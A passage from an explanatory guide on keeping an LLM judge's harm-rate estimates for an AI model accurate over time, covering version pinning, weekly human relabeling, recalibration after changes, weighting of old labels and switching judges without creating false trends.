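1. Pin the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and record them with every verdict.
2. Every week, rerun the judge on the fixed set of labelled outputs and compare its verdicts with last week's.
3. Every week, have people label a random sample, confirm any missed harms and update the capital.
4. Every quarter, estimate the error rates again, review the relabelled borderline outputs and restart the test from 1.
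5. Recalibrate immediately after an alarm, a new version of the assistant, a new judge or a change in the definition of harm.

Pinning a judge's version helps only while the provider keeps that version available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to one of the 12 judges. Developers should keep the judged outputs as well as the verdicts, so they can calibrate a replacement. The replacement still has to pass the usual acceptance test before use.

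After a trigger, the developer should base the published rate on fresh human labels from a random sample until it has measured the judge's new error rates. The margin of error will be wide, but that is better than a precise figure from an outdated calibration.

Old labels lose value at different speeds. For gradual changes, the developer can halve a label's weight every four weeks. At a steady 200 labels a week, the weighted labels eventually give an estimate as precise as one from 11 or 12 weeks of equally weighted labels. But four weeks after a sudden change, labels from before it still carry half the total weight. When the date of a change is known, the developer should drop the earlier labels it affects instead of letting them fade.

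### Keeping the trend comparable

Replacing the judge can create a false trend. In Sunkavalli's data on student essays, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have looked like a 133-point decline in the students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

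A developer who changes judges should have both grade the same outputs for at least a week. The harm rate in those outputs doesn't depend on which judge grades them, so the two corrected rates should agree. If the corrected rate is 3% with the old judge and 2.4% with the new one, then 0.6 points of any fall around the changeover comes from the switch.

The developer can then run the new judge on stored outputs from earlier periods, so that one judge produces the whole trend. The running example has 520,000 responses a year. Grading a random 2,000 from each week reduces the number to grade to 104,000, with a margin of about ±1.2 points on each week's flag rate. The new judge should also grade the old calibration sets, because its error rates may differ between last year's responses and this year's. If the developer hasn't kept the old outputs, the chart should show a break where the judge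 changed.

When the human standard changes, people have to relabel a sample of past outputs under the new rule. After the decision about medicine doses, they would need to reread only the responses that mention doses, because the new rule can't affect any other label.
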